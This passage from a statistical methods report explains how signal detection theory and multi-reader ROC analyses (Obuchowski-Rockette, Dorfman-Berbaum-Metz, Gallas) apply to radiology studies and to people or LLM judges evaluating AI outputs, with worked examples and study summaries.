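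Their remedy comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer treat each doctor as a small study and fit a summary ROC curve through all the doctors' points. The method needs only each doctor's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes. Unlike most intervals for averaged rates, its confidence interval reflects the number of doctors as well as the number of cases. They reanalysed five well-known studies, and for three of them compared the doctors' summary AUC with that of the AI:

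| Task | Doctors' summary AUC (95% interval) | AI's AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 22 dermatologists | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.94 (not reported) |
| Knee MRI, radiologists and surgeons | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) | 0.937 (0.895–0.980) |
| Pneumonia, 4 radiologists | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) | 0.77 (not reported) |

In the skin cancer study, the "average dermatologist" was below the AI's curve, although Oakden-Rayner and Palmer judged only four of the 22 dermatologists to be worse than that average. The pneumonia study reported that its AI, CheXNet, was significantly better than the average radiologist, but with only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia, the interval for the doctors easily includes the AI's 0.77. In the other two studies, one on mammograms and one on 301 people classifying skin lesions, the averaged points also fell below the summary curves.

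For most of the reanalysed studies, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the doctors' rates by eye from published graphs. A summary curve also relies on an assumed shape to extend beyond the doctors' actual points, and it could mislead if less skilled doctors are also stricter, as in the pneumonia data from Chan, Gentzkow and Yu. The 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that dermatologists were better than the AI. The general point about averaging is much stronger because it follows from the shape of the curve, and it applies equally when an LLM judge's full curve is compared with the averaged rates of several people.

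Averaging individual d′ values isn't always practical, because the estimates are very noisy when each person judges only a few outputs. *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) compares averaging with pooling everyone's judgments to find out when each is less biased. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling judgments only from people with similar skill and strictness.

### Recent studies of people

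Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested whether people can tell AI text from human text. Each of 3,824 people read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick the AI's answer and others the human's. With GPT-4's answers, d′ was 1.36 for people looking for the AI and 1.10 for those looking for the human. With GPT-5's answers, these values fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

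A statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People kept relying on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. A low d′ can therefore mean that evaluators are using an outdated cue, a problem that training might correct.

Each person made only one judgment, so Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair of texts. It therefore measures how hard the texts were to tell apart, not how skilled each person was. Their *c* measures a preference for the first or second answer rather than strictness.

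In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into small groups that worked together by text. Afterwards, 786 people made 1,572 judgments about whether their teammates were human. They labelled 31.7% of the AI agents as AI, but also 27.6% of the humans. Their d′ was 0.117 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.257), so they did little or no better than guessing.

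Yan and colleagues report a "slight tendency" to call teammates human, based on a β of 1.065. But β is always close to 1 when d′ is close to 0, however strong the bias. The same hit and false-alarm rates give a *c* of about 0.54, which indicates a substantial reluctance to call anyone AI. Part of this comes from counting "not sure" as a failure to flag, but *c* is still about 0.38 without those answers. Yan and colleagues also conclude from individual d′ values that participants were uniformly poor at the task, but each person made only about two judgments, so the data could hardly have identified a skilled minority.

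Peh and colleagues apply signal detection theory to people who check AI-assisted work. In their proposed test, the candidate receives a draft that contains both errors and true but surprising statements. Correcting an error is a hit, and changing a true statement is a false alarm. A test that counted only hits would reward a candidate who distrusted everything. So far, the evidence comes from simulated candidates. An AI playing an overly suspicious candidate mostly behaved like a careful one, so the simulation was a poor test of whether the scoring can identify overly suspicious candidates. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product.

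In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected labels suggested by an AI, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. They might have been worse at noticing errors, or they might have wanted more evidence before overruling the AI. Telling these explanations apart requires counting false alarms as well as missed errors.

### Recent studies of models

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 language models on deciding whether to refuse a request. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, using eight types of instruction at three levels of clarity.

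The type of instruction had a much larger effect on *c* than on d′ (partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.286 for *c* and 0.080 for d′). Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. Clearer instructions lowered the average *c* from 0.506 to 0.363 but hardly changed d′ (2.36 to 2.41). Three of the models received only 28 to 30 requests each. An LLM judge labelled the refusals, and one human rater agreed with 69% of its labels in a check of 105 responses.

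These results suggest that a more detailed definition of harm might make human evaluators stricter or more lenient without making them better at recognising it. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a courtroom example in which the wording of instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. An experiment to test this in people who judge AI outputs would have to measure both *c* and d′. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) makes the same separation for models deciding whether to act or hold back.

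### When the assumptions fail

**Unequal variances.** Bad outputs may vary more than good ones, since some are blatant and others subtle. Suppose the evidence from bad outputs has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A strict evaluator with a threshold at 0 would have a hit rate of 0.841, a false-alarm rate of 0.500 and a d′ of 1. A lenient one with a threshold at 2 would have rates of 0.500 and 0.023 and a d′ of 2. Both have the same skill, but the lenient evaluator's d′ is twice as high, so d′ no longer separates skill from strictness.

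Simple yes-or-no judgments cannot reveal the problem, but graded ratings can. If the distributions are normal, a plot of z(*H*) against z(*F*) is a straight line, and its slope is the standard deviation for good outputs divided by that for bad ones. A slope of 1 supports the equal-variance assumption. Otherwise, the area comes from the line's intercept and slope:

$$A_z = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{intercept}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{slope}^2}}\right)$$

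In the example, the intercept is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so the AUC is 0.81 for both evaluators. A slope other than 1 can come from the items rather than the evaluator. Pratte et al. (2010) show that averaging over easy and hard items can produce a lopsided ROC curve even if the variances are equal within each group.

Switching to a simpler measure doesn't avoid assumptions. Swets, a psychologist who studied measures of accuracy, argued that no approach to such data is model-free, because common indices imply their own models. Percentage accuracy, for example, ranked A above B only because their criteria differed.

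A single scale of evidence may not describe an evaluator who recognises instructions for malware but not dangerous drug doses. The dangerous doses look like good outputs to that evaluator, so the evidence from bad outputs has two peaks. The d′ then depends on the mix of harms in the study, and a stricter criterion would catch the missed doses only by also flagging many good outputs. *Fairness On The Ground* describes a related problem in which the model wrongly estimates a labeller's threshold when there are three peaks. Reporting results separately for each type of harm would help if there are enough cases.

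An evaluator's d′ can be negative if they take evidence for one answer as evidence for the other. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, notes that a bias towards one answer shifts the criterion for all texts alike, so it cannot explain discrimination below chance. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the human's answer, its d′ was −1.11, which a different criterion would not fix. The score was negative because GPT-4 associated longer answers with people, when the longer ones were usually its own.

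**A changing criterion lowers the measured d′.** If an evaluator worked like A in the morning and like B in the afternoon, and saw the same mix of outputs in each half, the day's combined results would give a d′ of 1.78, even though their skill never changed. Random variation in the criterion from one output to the next has a similar effect because it acts as extra noise. If the criterion's standard deviation is 0.5, a true d′ of 2 appears as about 1.79.

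In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts written by people or language models. After about 30 items, accuracy fell and participants increasingly answered "fake". The median participant judged only 12 items, so the evidence about long sessions comes from a minority. Still, the shift towards "fake" is a reason to compare *c* early and late in a session. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* calculated d′ and *c* for individual examiners and treated *c* as a description of their behaviour in that study, not a stable trait.

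**Too few bad outputs.** If an evaluator catches every bad output or flags no good ones, one of the z-values is infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs:

$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{n_{\text{bad}} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{n_{\text{good}} + 1}$$

An evaluator who catches 5 of 10 harmful outputs and flags none of 90 harmless ones has a corrected hit rate of 0.500, a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.0055, and a d′ of 2.54. A single false alarm would reduce d′ to 2.13.

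*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) tested this correction with 10,000 simulations for each combination of skill, criterion and number of trials. The correction always underestimated d′ on average, but it was usually less biased than the main alternative, which adjusts only rates of 0 or 1 and can err in either direction. For an evaluator with a true d′ of 1 who flagged 95% of good outputs, the alternative gave an average estimate of 0.56 after 100 trials. Extreme strictness can therefore look like low skill under either correction. Hautus recommends graded ratings, which make extreme rates less common.

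The correction also limits how high d′ can be in very small samples. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, each hit rate and false-alarm rate for a pair of texts was based on four judgments. The correction turns four out of four into 0.9 and zero out of four into 0.1, so no pair could have a d′ above about 2.56. When GPT-5 did the task, its average d′ was above 2 in both versions, close to that limit, so its true discrimination may have been higher.

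Even when no rate is extreme, a handful of bad outputs gives a very imprecise d′. The approximate standard error for one evaluator is:

$$SE(d') \approx \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_{\text{bad}}\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{good}}\,\varphi(z(F))^2}}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If evaluator A judged 10 bad and 90 good outputs, the 95% interval for d′ would run from about 1.0 to 3.0. With 50 of each, it would run from about 1.4 to 2.6. The total is 100 outputs in both cases, but most of the uncertainty in the first comes from having only 10 bad ones.

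## How do the Obuchowski-Rockette and Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz methods work?

An AUC describes one evaluator under one condition. To compare two conditions, researchers combine the AUCs of several evaluators, then estimate how much the average difference would change if other people had judged other cases. Radiologists usually do this with either the DBM method, which Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published in 1992, or the OR method, which Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. The calculations look different, but they give the same answer when their settings match. In the University of Iowa's *Software Background*, a laboratory that writes software for both methods recommends OR because its quantities are easier to interpret.

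### An example with five evaluators

Suppose a company wants to know whether people get better at spotting factual errors when an LLM judge's comments appear beside each answer. Five evaluators rate the same answers with and without the comments, and the company has reliable reference labels. These are their AUCs:

| Evaluator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without comments | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
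| With comments | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gain | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All five did better with the comments, but the average gain of 0.04 could still be partly luck. The company may have hired people who benefit from comments more than most, or chosen answers whose errors the comments happen to describe well.

A paired t-test on the five gains would account only for chance in which people were chosen, just as the interval computed from five percentages in the report's first example did.

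### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The OR method describes each AUC as a sum of five parts:

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\hat\theta_{ij}$ is the AUC of evaluator *j* under condition *i*.

- μ is the overall average, which is 0.84 in the example.
- τ is the effect of the condition, estimated at −0.02 without comments and +0.02 with them.
- *R* is the evaluator's general skill. Evaluator 4 averages 0.89, which is 0.05 above the overall average, and evaluator 3 averages 0.795, which is 0.045 below it.
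- τ*R* is the evaluator's personal response to the condition. Some people may simply get more out of comments than others.
- ε is the error, which covers luck in the choice of cases and the evaluator's own inconsistency.

The condition effect is fixed. The model treats *R* and τ*R* as random draws from normal distributions, with variances σ²<sub>R</sub> and σ²<sub>τR</sub>, because the five evaluators represent a larger population.

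An ordinary analysis of variance (ANOVA), the standard technique for dividing variation among its sources, assumes that the errors are independent. Here they are correlated, because everyone judged the same answers. Obuchowski and Rockette's method allows for this correlation and estimates its strength.

Imagine that the same five people judged one fresh set of answers after another. Their AUCs would rise on easy sets and fall on hard ones. Four numbers describe this variation:

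| | What it measures across sets of cases | Value in the example | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Var | How much one evaluator's AUC varies under one condition | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Cov1 | How far one evaluator's AUCs under two conditions vary together | 0.0006 | 0.75 |
| Cov2 | How far two evaluators' AUCs under the same condition vary together | 0.0003 | 0.38 |
| Cov3 | How far two evaluators' AUCs under different conditions vary together | 0.0002 | 0.25 |

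A Var of 0.0008 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.028, so an evaluator who scored 0.80 on these answers could easily have scored 0.77 or 0.83 on others.

Obuchowski and Rockette expected Cov1 to be the largest covariance and Cov3 the smallest. People usually agree more with themselves than with others, and Cov3 compares AUCs that share neither the person nor the condition. According to Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, it is enough to assume that Cov1 and Cov2 are each at least as large as Cov3 and that Cov3 is not negative. Even these assumptions can fail, as in an example from the online textbook chapter *Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, where one scanner is good for bone and the other for soft tissue. A set of patients that is easy on one may be hard on the other, which could make the correlation between conditions negative. The same could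 happen with two aids for evaluators if one exposes false facts and the other exposes faulty reasoning.

### Estimating the covariances from one set of cases

Researchers have only one set of cases, so they imitate fresh sets by recalculating the AUCs on altered versions of it. The jackknife leaves out one case at a time. For any two AUCs, θ and θ′, and *K* cases, the estimated covariance is:

$$\widehat{\text{Cov}} = \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\theta_{(k)} - \bar\theta_{(\cdot)}\right)\left(\theta'_{(k)} - \bar\theta'_{(\cdot)}\right)$$

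Here $\theta_{(k)}$ is the AUC without case *k*, and $\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}$ is the average of these leave-one-out AUCs. The formula adds up the products instead of averaging them because removing one case changes an AUC much less than drawing a new set of cases would. If θ and θ′ are the same AUC, the result is its variance. The analyst then averages the covariances over all pairs of the same kind. In the example, Cov1 is an average over five pairs of AUCs, one for each evaluator, and Cov2 is an average over 20, because there are ten pairs of evaluators under each of two conditions.

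The bootstrap repeatedly draws *K* cases at random, with replacement, from the original set. The DeLong method uses a direct formula but works only for the empirical AUC, which is calculated from the ratings without fitting a smooth curve.

The choice between the jackknife, the bootstrap and DeLong's method makes little difference if there are enough bootstrap samples. For one radiologist in a real study, *Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method* reports a Var of 0.00070 from the jackknife and 0.00069 from DeLong's method. The bootstrap gave 0.00058 with 200 samples and 0.00069 with 20,000. The jackknife has the advantage of working with any figure of merit, including hit rates.

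### From covariances to a test

One evaluator's gain is the difference between two AUCs, and its variance is 2(σ²<sub>τR</sub> + Var − Cov1). General skill is missing from this expression because it raises or lowers both AUCs equally. Two evaluators' gains have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3), because both people judged the same cases. The variance of the average of *J* gains is therefore:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average gain}) = \frac{2}{J}\left[\sigma^2_{\tau R} + \text{Var} - \text{Cov1} + (J-1)(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3})\right]$$

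Cov2 − Cov3 represents the luck that a t-test misses. Easy answers raise everyone's AUC under both conditions, which leaves the gain unchanged. But if the sample happens to contain many errors that the comments describe clearly, everyone's AUC rises only when the comments are visible. Cov2 includes both kinds of luck and Cov3 includes only the kind that affects both conditions, so subtracting Cov3 leaves the kind that can distort the comparison.

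Hiring more evaluators does not remove this luck. In the example, 2(Cov2 − Cov3) is 0.0002, so even thousands of evaluators judging the same answers would leave a standard error of about 0.014. Reducing the standard error further would require more answers.

In practice, the analyst does not estimate each part of the variance separately but calculates two "mean squares" from the AUCs. With *I* conditions, and dots for averages:

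$$MS(T) = \frac{J}{I-1}\sum_i\left(\hat\theta_{i\cdot} - \hat\theta_{\cdot\cdot}\right)^2$$

$$MS(TR) = \frac{1}{(I-1)(J-1)}\sum_i\sum_j\left(\hat\theta_{ij} - \hat\theta_{i\cdot} - \hat\theta_{\cdot j} + \hat\theta_{\cdot\cdot}\right)^2$$

MS(T) measures the difference between the conditions, and MS(TR) measures how much that difference varies between evaluators. The textbook chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* omits the final square in its formula for MS(TR), which must be a misprint because the unsquared terms always add up to zero.

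With two conditions, MS(T) is *J*/2 times the squared average gain, or 2.5 × 0.04² = 0.004, and MS(TR) is half the variance of the gains. The five gains differ from 0.04 by 0.01, −0.02, 0.03, −0.02 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0018, so the variance is 0.0018/4 = 0.00045, and MS(TR) is 0.000225.

The test statistic is:

$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{MS(TR) + J\max(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3},\, 0)} = \frac{0.004}{0.000225 + 5 \times 0.0001} \approx 5.5$$

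The denominator is the sum of the variation between evaluators and the chance error they share from judging the same cases. Here the cases contribute 0.0005 of the 0.000725 total, or more than two thirds.

The "max" replaces a negative estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 with zero. Negative estimates occur in real studies, even though the model doesn't allow the true difference to be negative. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a study in which four radiologists read 95 chest images in hard copy and soft copy. The estimated correlation was 0.38 for Cov2 and 0.40 for Cov3, so the estimated difference was negative.

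To turn *F* into a p-value, the analyst also needs the degrees of freedom, which describe how much information went into each part of the ratio. The numerator has *I* − 1, or 1 in the example. Hillis's formula for the denominator is:

$$df = \frac{\left[MS(TR) + J\max(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3},\, 0)\right]^2}{MS(TR)^2 / \left[(I-1)(J-1)\right]}$$

This gives about 41.5, and the p-value is about 0.024. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is:

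$$0.04 \pm t_{df}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{J}\left[MS(TR) + J\max(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3},\, 0)\right]}$$

The square root is the standard error, about 0.017, and the multiplier *t* is about 2.02, so the interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.074. The comments probably help, but the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to almost twice the observed gain.

### Why the original test was too cautious

Obuchowski and Rockette originally used (*I* − 1)(*J* − 1) degrees of freedom, which is only 4 in the example. The *F* statistic would still be 5.5, but the p-value would be about 0.079, and the interval would run from about −0.007 to 0.087. The company would then have no clear evidence that the comments help.

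Most of the denominator in the example comes from the covariances, which the analyst estimates from all the cases. The rest is MS(TR), which is a very rough estimate because it comes from only five gains. Four degrees of freedom would be right if the denominator contained only MS(TR). Hillis's formula treats the covariance part as known. It divides the denominator by MS(TR), squares the ratio, and multiplies the original 4 by the result, which here is (0.000725/0.000225)², or about 10.4. When the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 is zero or negative, the ratio is 1 and the degrees of freedom stay at 4.

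*Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* describes 2,000 simulated studies with no true difference. A valid test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 100 of them by chance, but the original test found none. With the different degrees of freedom that Hillis suggested, the false-positive rate rose to 5%. The simulations Obuchowski and Rockette used to check their method had not revealed this problem. According to the chapter, Robert Wagner doubted whether anyone could run a study as large as the original method seemed to require.

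In *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods*, Hillis (2007) called the original OR version "ultraconservative". The DBM method's degrees of freedom could come close to zero, which made some confidence intervals extremely wide. Hillis's formula solves both problems and works with either method.

### What a fixed or random factor allows one to conclude

The calculation so far treats both evaluators and cases as random. Let *S* stand for Cov2 − Cov3, or for zero if that estimate is negative. If the evaluators are fixed, the analyst uses:

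$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{(J-1)S + \text{Var} - \text{Cov1}}$$

The denominator then has infinite degrees of freedom, which is equivalent to using a chi-square test. If the cases are fixed, the statistic is:

$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{MS(TR)}$$

It has (*I* − 1)(*J* − 1) degrees of freedom in the denominator. With two conditions, this is the paired t-test on the gains.

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain | p | Who and what the conclusion covers |
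|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | 0.017 | 0.006 to 0.074 | 0.024 | Similar evaluators judging similar answers |
| Evaluators fixed | 0.015 | 0.010 to 0.070 | 0.010 | These five evaluators judging similar answers |
| Cases fixed | 0.009 | 0.014 to 0.066 | 0.014 | Similar evaluators judging these answers |

The interval is widest when readers and cases are both random because the conclusion covers more people and more answers. Treating the cases as fixed gives the smallest standard error, but the p-value is not the smallest because that analysis has only 4 degrees of freedom.

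All three p-values are below 0.05, but they support different decisions. The analysis with fixed evaluators is enough only if these five people will do all the company's checking. The analysis with fixed cases makes sense if the answers in the study are the only ones that matter, such as a help system's complete set of approved replies. It doesn't support claims about answers the model will write next month. The analyst should choose an analysis before seeing the results, when there is no temptation to pick the smallest p-value and describe the conclusion too broadly.

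*Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method* treats AI algorithms that read images as fixed readers because they are particular algorithms, not a random sample of possible ones. By the same reasoning, a study that compares two chosen LLM judges should treat them as fixed.

Evaluators may be unrepresentative even if the analysis treats them as random. *Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, from the same online textbook, warns that radiologists at one hospital tend to develop similar reading styles. A study at a single hospital can therefore underestimate how much readers vary and produce p-values that are too small. The same is likely true when the people evaluating AI outputs all attend one university or have had the same training.

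### The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method

The DBM method starts from the fact that an AUC describes a whole set of cases, whereas an ordinary ANOVA with cases as a factor needs a number for each case. According to a University of Iowa lecture announcement, this is why researchers cannot simply analyze reader performance measures with a conventional mixed model, another technique for data with several sources of variation.

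Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz used the jackknife to create a number for each case, called a pseudovalue:

$$Y_{ijk} = K\hat\theta_{ij} - (K-1)\hat\theta_{ij(k)}$$

Here $\hat\theta_{ij(k)}$ is the figure of merit without case *k*. If the figure of merit is an average score, the pseudovalue is the score for that case. For example, if three answers score 2, 3 and 4, the average is 3. Without the last answer, the average is 2.5, so the last answer's pseudovalue is 3 × 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 4.

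Pseudovalues for an AUC are less obvious. Suppose an evaluator rates two bad outputs 4 and 2 and two good outputs 3 and 1, where higher ratings mean worse outputs. The evaluator rates the bad output higher in three of the four pairs of one bad and one good output, so the AUC is 0.75.

| Output | Rating | AUC without this output | Pseudovalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 4 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Bad | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
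| Good | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

The two outputs in the wrongly ordered pair have low pseudovalues, and the other two have high ones. The average of the four is 0.75, the same as the actual AUC, but a single pseudovalue is not an AUC for one case, because it can be greater than 1. For some other figures of merit, the averages do not match exactly, and analysts shift the pseudovalues so that they do.

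The DBM method then applies a three-way ANOVA, with conditions, readers and cases as the three factors. Without subscripts, the model is:

$$Y = \mu + \tau + R + C + (\tau R) + (\tau C) + (RC) + (\tau RC) + \varepsilon$$

*C* is how easy a case is overall. τ*C* is how much easier a case is under one condition than another for everyone, so it does the same work as Cov2 − Cov3 in the OR method. *RC* reflects cases that a particular reader finds unusually easy or hard. If each person judges each case once under each condition, the last two terms cannot be told apart, but the test does not require separating them. With Hillis's correction, the test statistic is:

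$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{MS(TR) + \max\left[MS(TC) - MS(TRC),\, 0\right]}$$

The mean squares now come from the pseudovalues instead of the AUCs. MS(TC) measures how much the condition's effect varies between cases, and MS(TRC) measures the variation that the other terms don't explain.

### The objection to pseudovalues

An ordinary ANOVA assumes that the errors in its observations are independent, but each pseudovalue depends on all the cases. In the example above, if the evaluator had given the first good output a 1 instead of a 3, the AUC and all four pseudovalues would be 1. The pseudovalue of the bad output rated 4 would fall from 1.5 to 1, even though its own rating had not changed.

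Hillis, Berbaum and Metz listed three drawbacks of the original Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method in *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis* (2008). The method worked only with jackknife estimates, was substantially conservative, and had no satisfactory theoretical model. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* accepts the criticism of the independence assumption but argues that pseudovalues are justified for the empirical AUC, where they can serve as measures of performance on individual cases.

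A stronger defence is that the DBM method gives the same results as the OR method, which does not assume independence. Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods*, showed that the two methods' *F* statistics have the same form. The results are identical if both methods use the same accuracy measure, covariance estimation method and degrees of freedom. An analyst can therefore treat DBM as another way to calculate the OR test, without believing that pseudovalues are independent.

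### A real comparison of two scans

Smith and Hillis illustrate the OR method with a study of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. VanDyke and colleagues (1993) gave 114 patients, 45 of whom had a dissection, two types of MRI scan. Five radiologists rated every patient on both, using a scale from 1 (definitely no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection). *Significance Testing using the DBM Method* analyses the same data with pseudovalues, so the two calculations can be set side by side:

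| | DBM | DBM divided by 114 | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between scans, MS(T) | 0.547 | 0.00480 | 0.00480 |
| Variation in that difference between readers, MS(TR) | 0.0628 | 0.00055 | 0.00055 |
| Luck shared by all readers | 0.0599 | 0.00053 | 0.00053 |
| *F* | 4.46 | 4.46 | 4.46 |

The "luck" row contains MS(TC) − MS(TRC) for DBM and 5(Cov2 − Cov3) for OR. Each DBM quantity is the corresponding OR quantity multiplied by 114, the number of patients, and this factor cancels in the ratio.

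The average AUC was 0.897 for the cine scan, which shows the images as a moving sequence, and 0.941 for the spin-echo scan. The difference was 0.044, and its significance depended on which factors were random:

| Analysis | 95% interval for the difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both random | −0.0004 to 0.088 | 0.052 |
| Readers fixed | 0.007 to 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Cases fixed | 0.003 to 0.085 | 0.042 |

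The evidence that the spin-echo scan was better is fairly strong for these five radiologists and slightly weaker for radiologists in general. The p-values fall on either side of 0.05, but the lower limits of −0.0004 and 0.003 are so close that it would be a mistake to treat one analysis as a success and another as a failure. With the original OR degrees of freedom, the p-value for the analysis with both factors random would have been about 0.10.

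Four of the five radiologists had gains between 0.018 and 0.047. The fifth had a gain of 0.100, the only one that was statistically significant on its own. The analysis with random readers allows for the possibility that another group of five would not include anyone with such a large gain.

Smith and Hillis also analysed the data as if each type of scan had been used on different patients. The standard error rose from about 0.021 to 0.030, because variation in how hard the patients were to diagnose no longer cancelled out when the scans were compared.

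The result depended even more on the figure of merit. When Smith and Hillis fitted smooth ROC curves, the difference in average AUC was about the same, at 0.041, but the p-value rose to 0.13. One radiologist's ratings separated the patients so well that the fitted AUC for the spin-echo scan was exactly 1, and the software suggested using an empirical curve. When they counted ratings of 3 or more as positive, the average hit rate was 82% with one scan and 92% with the other (p = 0.020).

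The same ratings produced p-values of 0.020, 0.052 and 0.13 for three performance measures, which is a good reason to follow the FDA's advice to choose the measure in advance. The hit rate is also incomplete evidence, because it depends on a reader's strictness as well as skill.

### Gallas's variance estimate

Gallas published another approach in 2006. It uses the fact that an evaluator's empirical AUC is an average over all pairs of one bad output and one good one. A pair counts as 1 if the evaluator rated the bad output worse, ½ if the ratings are equal and 0 otherwise. This type of average is a U-statistic, and its variance can be estimated without the jackknife or bootstrap.

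The variance depends on how often two comparisons turn out the same way. Two comparisons can have the same or different evaluators, bad outputs, and good outputs, which makes eight combinations. Gallas's method calculates an average for each combination and uses the eight averages to estimate the variance. The estimate is unbiased, which means it would be right on average over many studies, although it can be far off in any one of them.

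According to *Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, a related method by Clarkson, Kupinski and Barrett justifies the DBM model probabilistically, but only for the empirical AUC. Gallas's open-source software implements their method.

Hillis later showed that when a study compares two conditions on the empirical AUC, Gallas's *F* statistic equals a version of the OR statistic that uses unbiased covariance estimates and does not replace a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero. Without that replacement, the estimated variance of the difference can be negative, in which case the test cannot be calculated. Gallas's test and the OR test also use different degrees of freedom.

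### What the Roe-Metz simulations tested

Real studies can't show how often a test is wrong, because nobody knows the true difference between the conditions. Researchers therefore test these methods on simulated readers. The usual simulation comes from Roe and Metz (1997), who generated each rating as a sum of random effects:

$$X_{ijkt} = \mu_t + R_{jt} + C_{kt} + (\tau R)_{ijt} + (\tau C)_{ikt} + (RC)_{jkt} + \varepsilon_{ijkt}$$

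Here *t* is the true state of the case, diseased or healthy. The mean $\mu_t$ is 0 for healthy cases and, in one common setting, 1.5 for diseased ones. The error variance and the variances of the terms that involve cases add up to 1. This is the equal-variance model of signal detection theory with a typical d′ of 1.5, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. Readers differ in skill because $R_{jt}$ can move a reader's ratings of diseased and healthy cases by different amounts.

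To test for false positives, researchers give both conditions the same average AUC and count how often the method finds a significant difference. In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, Hillis points out that conditions with equal averages can still differ, since one reader might do better with scanner A and another with scanner B. Hillis therefore also simulated conditions that were identical except for random error, which is close to comparing the same scanner at two slightly different radiation doses.

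Each row of the table comes from 8,000 simulated studies of each kind:

| Readers | Healthy + diseased cases | False positives, equal average AUC | False positives, identical conditions | Negative variance without the correction, identical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 + 25 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 25 + 25 | 4.9% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 25 + 25 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 50 + 50 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
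| 5 | 50 + 50 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 50 + 50 | 4.6% | 4.2% | 0.3% |

The corrected OR method's false-positive rate stays close to the intended 5%, although it is slightly too high with three readers and equal average AUCs. The last column also applies to Gallas's statistic. With three readers and 50 cases, about one study in ten produced a negative variance when the conditions were identical. When only the average AUCs were equal, the rate never exceeded 0.9%, so the problem rarely appeared in the usual simulations. It could matter for AI evaluation, where developers often compare two nearly identical versions of an interface or a set of instructions.

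These results are good evidence that the corrected method works for small radiology studies with roughly normal ratings. They are weaker evidence that it works for studies of people evaluating AI outputs. The simulated studies in the table had equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, whereas a red-team study might have ten harmful outputs among 200. The simulated readers' skills also followed a normal distribution, but a group of online workers might include a few who click at random.

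Researchers could run new simulations to test whether these differences matter. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* explains how to choose simulation settings that match the OR estimates from a real study. A researcher could use estimates from a pilot study of human evaluators of AI outputs to simulate similar data, then check the test's false positive rate before relying on it.

### Current software

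Radiology researchers still use both methods. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (2026), a dental study with 56 cases, used DBM pseudovalues within the OR framework, which it describes as the standard approach. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) used the DBM method in MRMCaov, a free R package.

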